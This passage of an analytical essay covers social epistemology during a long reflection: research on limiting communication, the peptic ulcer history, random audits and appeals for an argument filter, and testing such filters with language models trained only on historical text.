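Later work has weakened the case for restricting communication. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) repeated the simulations with larger differences between the treatments. With six researchers each running 1,000 trials a round, the advantage of poor communication fell to about 2 percentage points when the better treatment worked 51 percent of the time, and disappeared at 53 percent, where poor communication only slowed learning. Moral questions may be hard enough for Zollman's result to apply, but Rosenstock and colleagues argue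 that communities usually can't tell whether they are in such a situation. They consider less communication bad general advice, though they think the value of temporary diversity holds up well across models.

Zollman's main historical example is also doubtful. For decades, doctors blamed stomach ulcers mainly on acid, although bacteria cause most of them. In the usual account, doctors abandoned the bacterial theory because of a widely read 1954 study by Eddy Palmer, who found no bacteria in more than 1,000 patients but used a stain that doesn't show them well. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analysed the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's paper and found that researchers had already abandoned the theory. Earlier findings had failed to replicate, and treatments that reduced acid seemed to work. So the delay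 in accepting the bacterial theory isn't evidence that Palmer's results spread too widely, and Radomski and colleagues doubt that better examples will be easy to find.

*How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) reviews other ways to preserve minority views. In models, distrust between groups, secrecy and mild confirmation bias can help, but many of these would be unethical or impractical to promote. Experiments on people give conflicting results about whether more communication helps. In one, teams of six who saw all of each other's innovations failed to discover the most advanced technologies, while another found that poorly connected groups generally did worse. Wu and O'Connor prefer that funders coordinate research topics, that companies share their findings, and that institutions support scholars whom others tend to ignore.

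Funding unpopular ideas would suit a long reflection better than isolation would, because everyone could still hear the results. But someone must choose which ideas to fund, and an attacker could apply for the money. Wu and O'Connor also note that participants whose bias never changes can prevent a group from ever agreeing. Grants that last ten years and require a new argument for renewal would make it harder to sustain a refuted idea indefinitely, though they would also end support for some sound ideas that needed more time.

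### Reviewing a sample of what the filter blocks

Under any of these arrangements, a society still doesn't know how many sound ideas its filter blocks, because it doesn't learn which blocked arguments were sound (the problem of selective labels). It could estimate the number by drawing a small random sample of blocked arguments and giving each a careful hearing. Each hearing could be a deliberative poll whose members agree not to act on the argument for a year. This audit design is suggested here and has not been published as a proposal.

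The pledge filter blocked 827 arguments, of which 3 might have been sound if the filter was good, or 303 if it was poor. A random sample of 50 would probably contain no sound arguments in the first case and about 18 in the second, so auditing the sample would quickly expose a poor filter. The audit could miss smaller failures, because even if all 50 were bad, the filter might still be blocking about 45 sound arguments. If it blocked the only two transformative ideas in the thousand, a sample of 50 would have only about a 12 percent chance of including at least one of them.

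The audit can also fail if the citizens judging the ideas share the filter's biases. They will reject the same ideas, and the society will wrongly conclude that its filter works well. Choosing panels from communities with different beliefs would help, as would recording how many people changed their minds even when the majority didn't.

Attackers could exploit the sampling by sending many versions of one argument. If the society reviews 5 percent of blocked messages, someone who sends 100 versions has a 99 percent chance of getting at least one reviewed. Grouping similar messages and sampling from the groups would prevent this, but it might also put a subtly new argument in the same group as a crude old one.

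Appeals let authors ask for a second hearing instead of relying on luck. They work like a polyarchy, because an idea gets through if either the filter or the appeal panel accepts it. Suppose everyone blocked by the good filter appeals, and the panel passes 50 percent of sound arguments and 10 percent of bad ones. The panel would rescue one or two sound arguments and admit 82 bad ones. That would do slightly more harm than good even if blocking a sound argument is 49 times as harmful as admitting a bad one. With the poor filter, the panel would rescue about 150 sound arguments and admit about 52 bad ones. How generous appeals should be therefore depends on the filter, and a society needs something like the random audit to find out how good its filter is.

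Appeals also favour persistence. An attacker with a thousand accounts can appeal every time, while an honest author may give up after one refusal. A fee that the panel returns when an argument deserved a hearing would discourage the attacker, but it would have the same disadvantages as a deposit. A fair appeal also requires reasons for the original decision, which attackers can use to write a better draft. Neither appeals nor audits would recover the arguments that people like Ines never send. Anonymous submission might bring in some of these, but attackers would no longer risk their reputations.

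### Testing a filter on the past

A society could also test its filter on old controversies whose outcome it knows. The filter would have to use a model trained only on text from before the controversy, because modern models' training data includes the outcome.

Such models now exist. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913. They then measured the probability it assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events. That probability fell for events after 1913, while a modern model's stayed fairly level, so the cut-off seems to have worked. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) covers Polish writing from before 1918 and also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with cut-offs from 1913 to 1946. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) covers classical Chinese, with a cut-off in 1840.

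Researchers built these models mainly to study history and language, but the models could also be used to test a filter. Testers would collect moral and scientific arguments from after the cut-off, including some that people later accepted and some that were equally respectable at the time but later rejected. They would then measure how well the filter separated the two groups. A family of models with different cut-offs, such as Ranke-4B, would also let them estimate how long a filter delays an idea, by finding the earliest cut-off at which the filter admits it. They could also check whether a filter with a 1913 cut-off would pass the case for compulsory sterilisation and block the Catholic objections to it.

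This test would be especially useful for filters that treat surprise as a warning sign, as Tomas's did. If later-accepted arguments scored as high for surprise under the old model as later-rejected ones, surprise would indicate that an argument was new but not whether it was sound.

Current models are probably too weak for the test. TypewriterLM answered 43 percent of a set of easy school science questions correctly, compared with 77 percent for a smaller modern model. If it rejected a sound argument, it might have failed to follow the argument. Testers could check for this by asking it to judge similarly difficult arguments that people had already accepted by 1913.

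Later knowledge can also leak into the training text. Talkie-1930, a larger model with a 1930 cut-off, correctly named who was American president in 1936. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps and other modern additions from their books, but they say that removing every leak is difficult. They also warn that teaching a model trained on old text to follow instructions can introduce modern attitudes as well as modern language. To limit this, they built the model's example answers almost entirely from words in the historical documents. In a test of moral judgement, leaked attitudes would matter more than leaked facts such as a president's name, and they would be harder to notice. A developer who wanted a filter to pass the test could also leave some modern attitudes in the training text.

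Testers would also have few cases. If a filter admitted 24 of 30 ideas that were later accepted, its true admission rate for such ideas could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 90 percent. The answer key would contain only its writers' judgements, including any serious moral mistakes they still made.

A society in long reflection could collect better cases over time. Every century, it could store a copy of its filter and everything the filter had blocked, then let people a hundred years later judge the decisions. A thousand-year pledge would allow ten such reviews. The later judges would have grown up with the ideas the filter let through, so the society should also ask for judgements from people in any community that had used a different filter.
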